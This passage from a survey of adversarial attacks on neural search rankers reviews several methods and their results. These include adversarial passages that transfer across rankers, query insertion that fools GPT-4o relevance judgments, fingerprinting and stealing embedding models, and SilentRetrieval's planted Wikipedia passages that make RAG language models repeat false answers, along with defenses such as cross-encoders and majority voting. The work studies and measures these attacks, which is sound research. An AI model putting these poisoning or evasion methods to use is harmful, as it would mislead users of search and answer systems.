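| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 27.6% | 4.6% | 53.7% | 26.5% |
| RankZephyr | 19.0% | 5.6% | 41.1% | 23.5% |

The MS MARCO figures are lower partly because of the choice of test queries. The first stage had produced no examples good enough for training for 125 of the 200 test queries, so those 125 were probably harder than average.

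The attack was nearly as successful on the other two cross-encoders as on MiniLM. For the easier targets, its success rate was 60% to 70% of the MiniLM rate on the dense retriever and about half the MiniLM rate on RankZephyr. The drop was larger for the harder targets, especially with MS MARCO queries. Results for the 2020 TREC queries were close to those for 2019.

The team attributes RankZephyr's lower figures to the greater robustness of language-model rerankers. The way RankZephyr sorts a list may also matter. It sorts the last twenty passages, moves up ten places and repeats. In a list of 1,000, a passage at the very bottom has to finish in the top half of 99 groups in a row to reach the top ten. Unlike a cross-encoder, RankZephyr also reads competing passages side by side, so a passage that only hints at an answer may appear next to one that gives it.

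### Word strings and fluent sentences in the same test

The results for dense retrievers and for CRAFT aren't directly comparable, because the adversarial passages aimed at Contriever had to outrank more than 8 million others, while CRAFT's had to outrank about 1,000. *Led to Mislead* also tests earlier attacks on the same targets, which gives a fairer comparison between strings of words and fluent sentences. The table shows the share of the easier TREC 2019 targets that reached the top ten.

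| Attack | What it adds or changes | MiniLM | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Synonyms | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| PAT | Short phrase | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Brittle-BERT | String of words | 42.1% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 3.7% |
| IDEM | Sentence | 63.9% | 59.6% | 31.9% | 23.2% |
| AttChain | Rewritten passages | 64.8% | 59.0% | 41.1% | 30.9% |
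| EMPRA | Sentence | 78.7% | 75.1% | 49.9% | 32.1% |
| CRAFT | Sentence | 79.5% | 76.2% | 53.7% | 41.1% |

Brittle-BERT is the most informative of the older attacks because it chooses words by gradient without trying to make them readable. Its strings worked better on ELECTRA than on MiniLM, so they can transfer between cross-encoders. But they kept only 40% of their success rate on the dense retriever and 9% on RankZephyr. IDEM's sentences kept 50% on the dense retriever and 36% on RankZephyr. PRADA and PAT hardly worked on MiniLM, so their results provide little evidence about transfer.

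The team chose the targets by their MiniLM rank, so a few may already have been in another ranker's top ten before the attack. The paper doesn't give those starting ranks. About 3% of the targets were in the dense retriever's top ten after the PRADA and PAT attacks, and because both attacks are so weak, some of those documents may have been there already, though that wouldn't change the comparison much.

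CRAFT's lead over the other attacks is less certain. EMPRA's results on MiniLM for the easier targets in both TREC sets are identical to those *EMPRA* reports for the version that used a public BERT ranker. EMPRA's version with a substitute scored more than 14 points higher than CRAFT on each set. The comparison therefore seems to be between CRAFT, which was trained on the victim's rankings, and a version of EMPRA that never used a copy of the victim. PAT's very low score is also consistent with its results using the public ranker. If Brittle-BERT also used that ranker, its success on MiniLM was already a transfer from one ranker to another.

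### Passages that fool a retriever, a reranker and a judge

Some attacks work on several kinds of ranker without any optimization. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted a query into an unrelated passage, or an unrelated sentence into a relevant one. They tested the altered passages on BGE-large, a dense retriever that searched the whole collection, and on MonoT5-large, a reranker that reordered 100 candidates. They also had language models, including GPT-4o, grade each passage from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for perfectly relevant.

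The table shows how often the altered passage came first or received a 3. The inserted text was always at the start of the passage.

| What they inserted | BGE-large: first place | MonoT5-large: first place | GPT-4o: score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, once, in a random passage | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Query, three times, in a random passage | 12.0% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Query, once, in a nearly relevant passage | 54.6% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
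| Random sentence in a relevant passage | 8.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |
| Random sentence in a 100-word passage written by GPT-4o | 35.7% | 25.2% | 98.6% |

Inserting the query into a random passage almost never fooled GPT-4o, however many times the query was repeated. But when the passage was already rated fairly well (fifth place for the two rankers or a score of 2 for GPT-4o), inserting the query raised its rank or score with all three models. This is a mistake, because the query adds no information to the passage. In about 6% of these cases, though, adding the query lowered GPT-4o's score.

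How well query insertion works also depends on the kind of query. In CLIMATE-FEVER, a collection whose queries are claims about climate change, a single insertion moved random passages to first place 98.9% of the time with MonoT5-large and 18.1% with BGE-large. Llama-3.1, a smaller judge than GPT-4o, gave 4.5% of these passages a score of 3, compared with about 1% or less on the TREC queries. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because the queries are claims. Inserting a claim at least makes the document assert it, whereas inserting a question doesn't answer it.

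When a relevant passage contained a random sentence, GPT-4o often gave it the maximum score, but MonoT5-large never ranked it first. The passage may have faced a harder test with MonoT5-large, because it apparently had to compete with the original version. MonoT5-large still ranked it in the top five 42.1% of the time, and BGE-large did so 56.3% of the time.

The best place for the sentence also differed between rankers. Moving it from the start to the end of the passage raised MonoT5-large's top-five rate from 42.1% to 88.0% but lowered GPT-4o's rate of perfect scores from 53.2% to 30.6%. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of ranker is in use therefore can't choose a position that suits both.

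Tamber and Lin also checked whether the same passages fooled all three models, counting a passage as successful only if it ranked first or scored 3. When the attack inserted the query or its keywords, many of the same passages fooled both BGE-large and MonoT5-large, but very few fooled GPT-4o. When it inserted random sentences, a large number fooled GPT-4o, and many of these also ranked first with one or both of the other models, though some passages fooled only one model.

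The overlap for random sentences is partly due to GPT-4o's high scores for nearly all the passages. GPT-4o wrote the relevant passages for this comparison, and in the 100-word version it gave 98.6% of the altered passages a 3. If all three models received the same passages, at least 94% of those that came first with either ranker must also have received a 3. GPT-4o may also give its own writing higher scores. So the overlap doesn't show that the three models share a specific weakness.

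Only GPT-4o's perfect scores are clearly mistakes. A 2 could be correct, because the grading instructions define it as a passage whose answer may be unclear or hidden among irrelevant material, which is a fair description of a relevant passage with a stray sentence in it.

### Does the text exploit a flaw or just look relevant?

The texts that transfer all contain material related to the query, which every ranker has learned to score highly. IDEM's sentences do, and CRAFT's have to include at least five key terms in about 20 words. Contriever's strings matched the trigger only in Contriever's own vector space. Fluency alone doesn't explain why some texts transfer. Tamber and Lin also put the query at the start of passages made of random words. With three copies of the query, these passages came first 38.6% of the time with BGE-large and 39.0% with MonoT5-large, more often than real but unrelated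 passages did.

On the easier TREC 2019 targets, CRAFT's lead over EMPRA grew from 0.8 points on MiniLM to 3.8 on the dense retriever and 9.0 on RankZephyr. The lead should have shrunk if CRAFT had mainly learned MiniLM's peculiarities. CRAFT's sentences also read better than EMPRA's, and a language-model reranker may give more weight to that. On the harder targets, CRAFT's lead was 12.7 points on MiniLM and between 8 and 9.1 on the other four rankers. Some of what it learned there may therefore apply only to MiniLM, but most of it also works on the other rankers.

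Even so, text that many rankers score as relevant needn't be useful to a reader. In one example from *Led to Mislead*, the query is about how to fill out an income tax return, and the target passage explains tax forms for employees of a religious congregation. CRAFT added a sentence saying that filling out a return involves checking each section carefully, and the passage rose from 72nd place to 4th. The sentence is about tax returns, but someone filling one out would learn almost nothing from it. Rankers of several kinds share the flaw of scoring a passage higher for being on the subject, even when it doesn't help the reader.

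CRAFT's failures suggest that the rankers respond to meaning to some extent. The team had a language model sort 200 failed attempts by the most likely reason. For 67 of the 100 harder targets, the added sentence was off the subject or didn't fit the rest of the document. For example, one query asked about the length of a day on Venus, but the target was about how many days disability hearings take, and adding a sentence about Venus didn't work. For the 100 easier targets, the most common reason, with 40 cases, was that the sentence repeated what the document already said. These reasons are the model's guesses from reading the text, and nobody tested them by changing the sentences.

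A better test would use sentences from a writer that had never seen MiniLM's rankings. GPT-4 rewrote text without using any ranker in the *EMPRA* experiments, and the results suggest that text can gain a lot by looking relevant. If sentences written this way lost as much effectiveness between MiniLM and RankZephyr as CRAFT's do, the loss would come from RankZephyr being harder to fool. If they lost less, part of the success of CRAFT's sentences would probably come from MiniLM's peculiarities. The team could also have tested the model from before the third stage on all five rankers, but it reports that stage's benefit only for MiniLM.

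## Can the attacker identify the victim's model instead of copying it?

A string that fools one dense retriever rarely fools another, but an attacker who knows which retriever the victim runs only has to fool that one. Many systems use an off-the-shelf embedding model, the network that a dense retriever uses to turn text into vectors. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) lists the search engine Meilisearch and the chat program OpenWebUI among software that uses open models. One small open model, MiniLM-L6, had over 300 million downloads by February 2025.

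An attacker who downloads the victim's own model has a substitute that gives every document, including adversarial ones, the same score as the victim. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, shows how effective this can be. It uses the model's gradients to choose a string that moves the passage's vector towards the average vector of a sample of queries, and appends that string to the attacker's message. Against a single known query, the passage consistently ranked first. Against queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, the attack reached the top results for most queries with passages amounting to at most 0.0001% of the collection, or about nine passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO. The results varied a lot among the nine models tested, and Contriever, which Chaudhari and colleagues attacked, was unusually easy to fool.

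### Matching the passages a system returns

*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) describes TellTail, a method for identifying which model a system runs by sending it queries. The attacker starts with a list of candidate models that they can run.

If the system shows the passages it retrieves, the attacker sends it 20 ordinary questions and saves all the results. The attacker then searches the pooled passages with each candidate model, using the same 20 questions. A candidate passes if its results match the system's for every question.

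The attacker doesn't need the rest of the victim's documents, because a dense retriever scores each passage independently of the others. Suppose the victim's system ranks passages A, B and C first, in that order, out of several million. The same model will also rank them first in a collection of 100 passages that includes them, since removing lower-scoring passages can't change the order of the rest. The attacker can therefore rule out a candidate model if its top results differ from the victim's on even one question.

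Garra and colleagues tested 53 retrievers on MS MARCO and could identify all of them when the system showed its results in order. The first two results for each of the 20 questions were enough, as were the first ten results for a single question.

The choice of questions matters when a system lists its sources in no particular order, as many do. With 20 unrelated questions, TellTail identified the model correctly at most 58% of the time, even with 50 results per question. If one question is about spiny lobsters and another about nicotine lozenges, almost any model will pick the lobster passages for the lobster question. With 20 questions about Harry Potter, many of the saved passages suit several questions, so the models' choices differ more. This raised the success rate to 69.8% with three results per question and to about 95% with five.

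Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) use a simpler version of this matching in *Embedding Inference Attack*. They assume that the attacker has the system's documents and that the victim's model is on the list, so the attacker only has to cross off each candidate whose results differ from the victim's. They generated 7,433 questions from MS MARCO passages and tested 13 open models. When the system returned three unordered results, any one of 1,249 questions was enough to distinguish all the models. With five results, the number of such questions rose to 4,547. Meaningless strings of letters worked even better, and all 11 they tried distinguished all the models.

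### Queries that work on only one model

If the system shows very few results, or only an answer written by a language model, TellTail uses queries designed for each candidate. It applies GASLITE to the query instead of the document. The attacker takes an ordinary question $q$ and adds a string $s$ of 30 tokens, chosen to satisfy

$$s_R = \arg\max_{s}\; \operatorname{sim}\bigl(R(q \oplus s),\, z_R\bigr)$$

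where $R$ is the candidate model, $R(q \oplus s)$ is its vector for the lengthened question, and $z_R$ is its vector for a passage on an unrelated subject. If the system runs that model, a question about the placebo effect might bring up a passage about basketball. On any other model, it should not.

At first, many of these queries also worked on the wrong models, because the optimizer filled them with words from the target passage. Garra and colleagues therefore banned those words and others close to them in meaning, which for most models meant half the vocabulary. Before the ban, the target passage reached the top three 99.4% of the time on the intended model and 56.2% on other models. After the ban, the figures were 91.4% and 3.0%.

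This also helps explain why some adversarial text transfers between retrievers. Strings that used the target's vocabulary often worked on other models, while strings without it hardly ever did. Only the permitted words differed between the two cases, not the optimizer or the models. The attacker altered the query here, but a dense retriever compares the query and document vectors in the same way whichever text the attacker changes.

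With three unordered results, these queries identified the model correctly in 50 of 53 cases (94.3%). They require more traffic than the ordinary questions because the attacker sends 20 questions to collect target passages and then 20 queries for each of 19 candidates, 400 in total.

When the attacker sees only the answer, one unusual passage may not affect it, so the attacker targets a whole subject. The target $z_R$ becomes the average vector of ten invented passages about Harry Potter. Each query asks the language model to describe the material it has received, mentions George Washington, and ends with the optimized string. A query matches if the answer describes material about Harry Potter, and a candidate passes if more than half of its ten queries match. The method took 190 queries and was right for 49 of the 53 retrievers (92.5%). On the intended model, an average of 90 of the first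 100 passages were about Harry Potter, compared with fewer than four on the other models.

### Models that are not on the list

Garra and colleagues gave the attacker only 19 of the 53 retrievers. If exactly one candidate passes, TellTail returns its name. If none passes, it returns "unknown", which is correct when the victim uses one of the other 34. If several pass, it returns no answer, which counts as a failure.

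The success rates therefore include correct "unknown" answers. An attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right 64% of the time, which is better than TellTail did with unrelated questions and unordered results. The rates of 94.3% and 92.5% are still far above this baseline.

Some errors involved closely related models. TellTail misidentified version 1 of the Nomic embedding model as version 1.5, and in the answers-only test every query written for version 1.5 also worked on version 1. Such a mistake may matter little to the attacker, since a document written for one version might also work on the other. TellTail also misidentified gte-base as bge-base, and Garra and colleagues found no clear reason why.

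### Chunking, query rewriting and reordering

Real applications do more than pass a query to a retriever, so Garra and colleagues tested the attack on their own installation of OpenWebUI, which they loaded with a Harry Potter novel and several computer science textbooks. OpenWebUI cut the books into chunks of 1,000 characters, and a language model rewrote each query before the search. The researchers also switched on a reranker, which chose the three best chunks from the retriever's first 100. With access to only the final answers, the attack correctly identified 44 of the 53 retrievers (83.0%).

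It recognized 16 of the 19 candidates and mistook six of the 34 outsiders for candidates, so an attacker who trusted the result would have attacked the wrong model fairly often. Garra and colleagues suspect that the small library caused these errors. The library covers only two subjects, so any string that pushes the query away from computer science pushes it towards Harry Potter.

Chunking evidently didn't prevent the attack, though its effect wasn't measured separately. Each query was aimed at the average of ten passages from the novel, so the attack didn't depend on where OpenWebUI split the text.

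Query rewriting weakened the attack the most. Before each query, the attacker asked the language model to search for the next message word for word, but it didn't always comply. The share of queries that filled the top three entirely with Harry Potter chunks on their intended model was 96.3% without rewriting and 84.2% with it. The queries are fragile, and cutting them in half lowered the share to 35.3%. All three candidates that the attack missed were models whose queries worked much less well after rewriting.

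The reranker made almost no difference. In 6,395 pairs of runs where the retriever received the same rewritten query, adding the reranker never changed whether the top three chunks were all about Harry Potter. For most queries written for the model in use, all 100 chunks the reranker received were about Harry Potter, so reordering them could not bring another topic into the top three.

Reranking should be a bigger obstacle when the attacker compares result lists, because a reranker changes which passages come first, so even the correct candidate would usually fail to match. Raelijohn and colleagues report that more questions separated the models when the victim had a reranker (1,860) than when it did not (1,249). But the candidates in that test ran without a reranker, so a difference between two lists did not show that the models were different.

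Neither team tested its method on another company's live service, and Garra and colleagues leave systems that combine dense retrieval with BM25 for later work. They also stop after identifying the model. The argument that identification is a first step towards manipulating results therefore depends on combining their experiments with those on GASLITE, in which the attacker knew the model from the start.

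### Copying a model from its vectors

Some systems use a commercial embedding model that the attacker can't download but can pay to use. The attacker can buy vectors for a query and a draft document, compute their similarity, and revise the draft to raise it without showing the draft to the search system. One of TellTail's 19 candidates, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, was a model of this kind. A version of GASLITE that doesn't need the model's weights generated the queries for it.

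An attacker who wants gradients can use the purchased vectors to train a local copy of the model. In *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) copied sentence encoders with as few as one query for every 40 examples in the victim's training data. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial models built for search, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0.

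They bought vectors for MS MARCO queries and passages and trained BERT models to reproduce them. For $n$ texts, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i \cdot s_i}{\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert s_i\rVert}$$

where $t_i$ is the service's vector for text $i$ and $s_i$ is the copy's. Each text contributes −1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Imitation from result lists needs examples of documents that the victim ranked lower, but this method doesn't, because a model that reproduced every vector would also reproduce every ranking.

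The largest training set had 8.7 million texts. Tamber and colleagues estimate that the vectors cost $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere, and that renting a graphics processor for the 268 hours needed to train the larger BERT model would cost about $198. By these estimates, either copy cost less than $300 in total.

The table gives search quality on a 100-point scale (nDCG@10), with higher scores when relevant results are nearer the top. The TREC queries run against MS MARCO, which the copies were trained on. BEIR is a set of 17 other collections.

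| Model | TREC 2019 and 2020 | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's model | 71.1 | 52.8 |
| Copy of Cohere's model | 71.8 | 47.1 |
| Copy for queries, Cohere's model for documents | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| OpenAI's model | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy of OpenAI's model | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Copy for queries, OpenAI's model for documents | 69.1 | 47.4 |

Tests that mix the two models are a better measure of a copy than search quality alone, because a model can search well without being a good copy. These tests compare a query vector from the copy with document vectors from the original, which only works if the two models place texts in nearly the same positions. For Cohere, mixing the models lowered the BEIR score by less than a point.

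Cohere's model was also easier to copy with less data. A smaller BERT trained on 100,000 of its vectors, which would cost about a dollar, scored 67.5 on the TREC queries, compared with 59.4 when trained on the same number of OpenAI's vectors. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its model from BERT, which would mean the copy started from a closely related model. One reason for their suspicion is that Cohere's published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a BERT tokenizer.

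They mention search manipulation as a motive for model theft but don't test adversarial documents. Strings written to attack Contriever mostly failed on a version of Contriever with further training, so even a very similar model may not be similar enough for such attacks.

### How much a vector reveals

A vector contains far more information than a ranked list. An ordered list of ten passages from MS MARCO's 8.8 million can convey at most about 231 bits. A vector from OpenAI's larger model has 3,072 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits even if each is rounded to eight bits, the precision at which Garra and colleagues stored their passage vectors. That is about a hundred times as many bits, though not all of them are useful for training. A vector also gives the text's exact position, rather than only comparisons.

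A single vector can be enough to identify the model that produced it. In Jina AI's *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values*, a small classifier given the digits of one vector picked the right combination of model and task from 68 possibilities 87% of the time. This helps an attacker more with a leaked database than with a paid service, since paying customers already know which model they are using.

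### Which systems each method can reach

| | Imitation | Identification | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | Ranked results | Results or answers | Vectors |
| Queries needed | Usually thousands, to the search system | 1 to 400, to the search system | 100,000 to 8.7 million texts, to the embedding service |
| What the attacker gets | An approximate copy | The name of the model | An approximate copy |
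| What it requires | Enough result lists | A candidate list that includes the victim's model | A service that sells the model's vectors |

An attacker can combine these methods. Theft never involves the search system, so the attacker first has to learn which service the system uses, and TellTail could identify it. If the model turns out to be open, the attacker doesn't need to copy it.

Identification and theft both depend on the victim using a model that other people can run or rent. If a company trains its own ranker and uses it only inside its own search engine, the attacker has no available model to match it to and can't buy its vectors. At best, TellTail would correctly return "unknown". Even if the attacker identifies an off-the-shelf retriever, this helps get a document into the list of candidates, but a private cross-encoder may still decide the final order. An attacker who wants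 a model to practise on must then imitate the private ranker from its results, or use a public model and hope the attack transfers.

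## What does a full search engine add that the experiments leave out?

Imitating a private ranker from its results is harder for an attacker on the open web than in the laboratory. Most of the experiments make four assumptions that can all fail on a public search engine: the target document is already a candidate, one relevance model decides the order, the attacker can collect long result lists, and nothing changes between the first query and the final test.

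### Becoming a candidate

Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ranked the altered text within a fixed list of candidates, so their pages never had to be crawled, indexed or retrieved. The fixed list also hides a way the attack can backfire. Suppose PRADA changes the query word "boil" to "simmer" on a page about eggs because the cross-encoder scores the new wording higher. In the experiment, the page stays among the 100 candidates even if its BM25 score falls. In an engine that uses BM25 for first-stage retrieval, the page may drop off the list, and the cross-encoder would then never score it. Attacks that add text carry less of this risk because they keep the original words.

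Attacks on dense retrievers do test first-stage retrieval, but they assume that the attacker can get a document into the collection. Anyone can publish a web page, but only people with permission can add documents to a company's internal library. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) looked at Wikipedia, an intermediate case that anyone can edit but volunteers patrol. Three people with editing experience judged whether 150 adversarial passages would survive a first review. They expected 78% of Qian's fluent passages to survive, compared with 34% and 12% for two older attacks that produce less readable text. Qian treats this result as only suggestive, since real patrollers can also consider the account's history and the rest of the page, and other editors can remove the text later.

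### Adding BM25 and a cross-encoder

SilentRetrieval attacks retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker plants one passage for each question and tries to make a language model repeat a false answer from it. Qian tested the attack on a dense retriever alone and then on systems with more stages, so the results give some idea of how much protection the extra stages offer.

The attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the question, adjusted to about 100 tokens. It uses Contriever's gradients to propose new tokens, changes three at a time, and looks for the text $d$ that maximizes

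$$\operatorname{sim}\bigl(E(q), E(d)\bigr) - 0.1 \cdot \max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{PPL}(d) - 50\bigr)$$

where $E$ is the retriever's encoder and $q$ is the question. PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. It is low for ordinary prose (28.4 on average in Qian's main collection) and high for word salad. A perplexity of 45 costs the attacker nothing, while 53 takes 0.3 off the score. The method also discards any rewrite with a perplexity above 50. Finally, the language model Llama-2 adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage.

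The main test used 3,452 questions and 361,000 Wikipedia passages. The last column shows how often the language model endorsed the false answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| What ranks the passages | Planted passage in top 5 | In top 10 | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense retriever and cross-encoder | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Dense retriever and BM25 | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
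| Dense retriever, BM25 and cross-encoder | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The cross-encoder lowered the top-10 rate by 11.4 points and BM25 lowered it by 5.4. Together they lowered it by 17.3, slightly more than the sum, so each stage seems to stop passages that the other lets through. Larger cross-encoders helped a little more. Without BM25, the top-10 rate was 68.9% with a larger MiniLM and 68.4% with MonoT5-base. The full pipeline still let through about four-fifths as many planted passages as the dense retriever alone.

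These rates measure how often the attack keeps a copy of the first-ranked passage near the top after adding a false claim, not how well it promotes an obscure page. An exact copy would share first place, but adding the claim without the gradient step left only 38.2% of the passages in the top ten. When Qian started from random passages in the collection, the rate fell by 22.1 points, from 85.2% to about 63%. This lower rate is a better guide for an attacker with an unrelated page to promote, but Qian didn't test those passages against BM25 or a cross-encoder. BM25 may have stopped so few of the main passages because they began as good answers and already contained the right words. A web engine might also filter out near-copies of its own top result, which Qian's pipeline doesn't do.

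The 84.6% itself may be too high. Qian reports exactly this rate for the rewritten passage alone, with a stock sentence added, and with Llama-2's sentence added, explaining that all three share the same rewritten text. But a dense retriever encodes the whole passage, so different endings should move at least a few passages into or out of the top ten. If Qian measured retrieval before adding the sentence, the finished documents would probably reach the top ten less often.

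An attacker who has the system's cross-encoder can recover some of the loss. When Qian added the cross-encoder's score to the attack's objective, the top-10 rate rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, and from 67.3% to 71.6% in the system that also used BM25. Writing each document then took 42 or 51 minutes instead of 15. The test used the same family of cross-encoder for attack and defence. An attacker without access to the model would need a substitute, and Qian didn't try one.

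Qian also tested a safeguard that acts after retrieval. The language model answers from each passage separately and the system takes the majority answer, so a planted passage gets only one vote. With five passages, this cut the rate of false answers from 57.5% to 38.2%. Combining it with BM25 and the cross-encoder cut the rate to 25.6%, but responses took six times as long as usual.

### Larger collections and other retrievers

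A bigger collection gives the planted passage more competitors. In Qian's tests, the top-10 rate was 86.4% among 100,000 passages, 81.4% among a million and 74.2% among 21 million, so it fell by about five points with each tenfold increase. This trend may not continue on the web. Qian enlarged the collection with passages sampled from across Wikipedia, most of which are unrelated to any particular question. For a query that brings in money, a larger index is likely to contain many more pages written to rank for it.

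The attack also transferred to retrievers whose gradients it had not used. Qian wrote every passage with Contriever and then tested the passages on five other retrievers.

| Retriever | Planted passage in top 10 | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (used to write the passages) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
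| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere's embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |

The average for the five new retrievers is 64.7%. ColBERTv2 differs most in design because it keeps a separate vector for every token and matches them one by one, but Cohere's model was harder to fool.

These results look very different from those of Chaudhari and colleagues, whose strings for Contriever never reached DPR's top five. This is probably because Qian's passages are readable text on the right subject. They also began as the top result for the question, so another good retriever would probably have ranked many of the originals highly too. Qian doesn't report how the other five retrievers ranked the originals, or the originals with only the false sentence added, so it isn't clear how much of the 64.7% comes from the optimization.

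For the two commercial models, Qian left the finished passages unchanged, used each model to re-index the same collection with those passages included, and ran the same questions. This tests OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models inside a laboratory search system, but not either company's own search service or any crawler, spam filter or private reranker it might use. Qian cautions that the results are evidence of transfer from a substitute, rather than of an attack that adapts to an unknown system, and lists the need for a retriever's gradients as a limitation.

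### Links, clicks and other signals

Even a perfect copy of the relevance model would not predict a page's rank if the engine also ranks pages by who links to them and what users do when they see them. Much of what the public knows about these signals at Google comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*.

According to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site that covered the 2025 ruling on remedies, Google calculates a quality score for pages. One component is PageRank, which measures a page's importance from the links to it, but most of the signal comes from the page itself. Google also uses a neural ranking model called RankEmbed BERT, trained on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. A system called Glue records each query, the user's language, location and device, the results shown, and what the user clicked or hovered over.

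Clicks appear to matter a great deal. The court filing republished as *Here’s Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines* quotes an internal document on the human reactions that Google uses to judge pages: "The form of reaction we rely upon most heavily in web ranking is clicks". *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, apparently from the same filing, cites a Google witness as saying that Navboost, one of the company's key algorithms, uses 13 months of user data. The filing seems to be from the plaintiffs, who had reason to stress the value of this data because they argued that Google's contracts kept it from rivals. But the statements come from Google's documents and staff.

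The balance between neural models and other signals is less clear. Hobo Web, a search marketing site, concludes from the proceedings that Google's ranking still relies mainly on hand-built signals, and that machine-learning models such as RankBrain add further signals, often at later stages. If this practitioner's reading is right, a text ranker like the ones in the experiments would correspond to only part of the system.

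Signals other than text, such as links and clicks, interfere with copying the ranker as well as attacking it. In a simplified case, suppose the engine adds a text score to a score for everything else. Page A scores 2.0 for text and 1.5 for links and clicks, and page B scores 3.0 for text and 0.2 for links and clicks. The engine ranks A first, by 3.5 to 3.2. A substitute that uses only the text will learn from this pair that A's text fits the query better, although the engine's text model scores B higher. These errors may cancel out over many lists if links and clicks are unrelated to wording. But if well-known sites tend to share a style, the substitute will learn to reward that style, and an attacker who imitates it will not gain those sites' links.

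A new page also starts with few links and no record of clicks, so its text has to compensate for both. If it does reach the top, users' clicks can push it down again. Microsoft's witness Parakhin testified that when people click a result and come straight back, the engine learns which results are good and can memorize them for that query. This suggests that adversarial text would work best on rare queries, where there are few clicks to outweigh it, but those queries also bring fewer visitors. None of the ranking experiments described so far includes links or clicks, so they don't measure the size of these effects.

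In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share certain index and user-interaction data, but not its advertising data, with "Qualified Competitors". For an approved rival building a similar ranker, that data could be much more useful than result lists. An ordinary attacker would still have to work from the results page.

### What it costs to watch the results

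An attacker who saw only the first page of ten results would get 45 pairs per query. Liu and colleagues took 2.8 million pairs from 6,980 lists, and the attacker would need about 62,000 queries to collect as many. At one query every ten seconds, that would take about a week.

Opening more pages for each query takes fewer page views than opening only the first page for more queries, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of results. Three pages show 30 results, which make 435 pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained a copy on only the first 29 results for each query, its top-10 overlap with MiniLM was three points below that of their best design. On that evidence, three pages for each of the 6,980 queries, about 21,000 page views, would be nearly enough. The 62,000 first pages would cover many more subjects, though, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare the two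 approaches.

Google reportedly stopped showing 100 results on one page in September 2025, so an attacker who wants 100 results for a query would now need ten requests instead of one. Collecting 6,980 such lists would take 69,800 requests. The change has little effect on an attacker who needs only the first three pages. Google has also reportedly taken legal action against companies that scrape its results. If these companies stopped selling the data, attackers would have to collect it themselves and get around any limits the engine places on automated queries.

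Collecting the results pages is only part of the attacker's work. In the experiments, the researchers already have the text of every passage in MS MARCO. On the web, the attacker has to download the pages behind the links, up to 620,000 of them for 62,000 queries, and work out which text on each page the engine uses. The order of the results also may not come from a single ranker. Hobo Web describes Glue as the system that places features such as video carousels among the ordinary links.

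These numbers come from one laboratory design, and an attacker interested in a single subject could probably use far fewer queries. But the engine's lists would be messier than MiniLM's. If the engine adjusts results to the user's location or device, or changes its ranking during the week of collection, two lists may be inconsistent for reasons that the substitute can't learn from the text.

### When the pages and the ranker change

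In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested an attack called RELEVANT on a ranker that changes over time. People phrase the same request in many ways, so RELEVANT looks for one change that promotes a page for a whole group of related queries.

The experiment used 200 groups of 20 queries, mostly from a log of searches that led to clicks on MS MARCO documents. Each group was paired with ten documents with an average rank between 95 and 100. The stronger version of RELEVANT uses reinforcement learning to choose five words to add to the start of the document. After each word, the program uses the substitute's scores to compare the document with a higher-ranked competitor for every query. It receives a penalty if the document loses on even one query, and otherwise a reward based on the document's largest lead. When the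 victim did not change, 48.6% of the altered documents rose for all 20 queries.

A single change can be less effective when the wording of the question varies. In Qian's experiment, 32.3% of the attacks that had produced a false answer stopped working when the question was reworded. Qian examined 200 of these failures, and in 43.5% of them the new wording had changed which passages the retriever found.

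Liu, Zhang and colleagues then changed the victim in three ways, each over four rounds. In the first test, they started with 60% of the documents and added 10% in each round. In the second, they removed 10% of the documents per round. In the third, they treated any document that had risen more than 20 places as suspicious and retrained the victim with it as an example of an irrelevant result. After every round, they trained the substitute for one more pass on the victim's new results instead of starting again.

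The table compares RELEVANT with a simple baseline that puts random words from the group's queries at the start of the document and never changes them.

| What changed | RELEVANT: places gained | RELEVANT: top 10 | Query words: places gained | Query words: top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.7 | 6.5% | 32.6 | 4.3% |
| Documents added | 34.2 | 3.2% | 30.1 | 3.9% |
| Documents removed | 55.3 | 15.8% | 46.2 | 10.1% |
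| Victim retrained against promoted documents | 17.4 | 0.8% | 7.2 | 0.0% |

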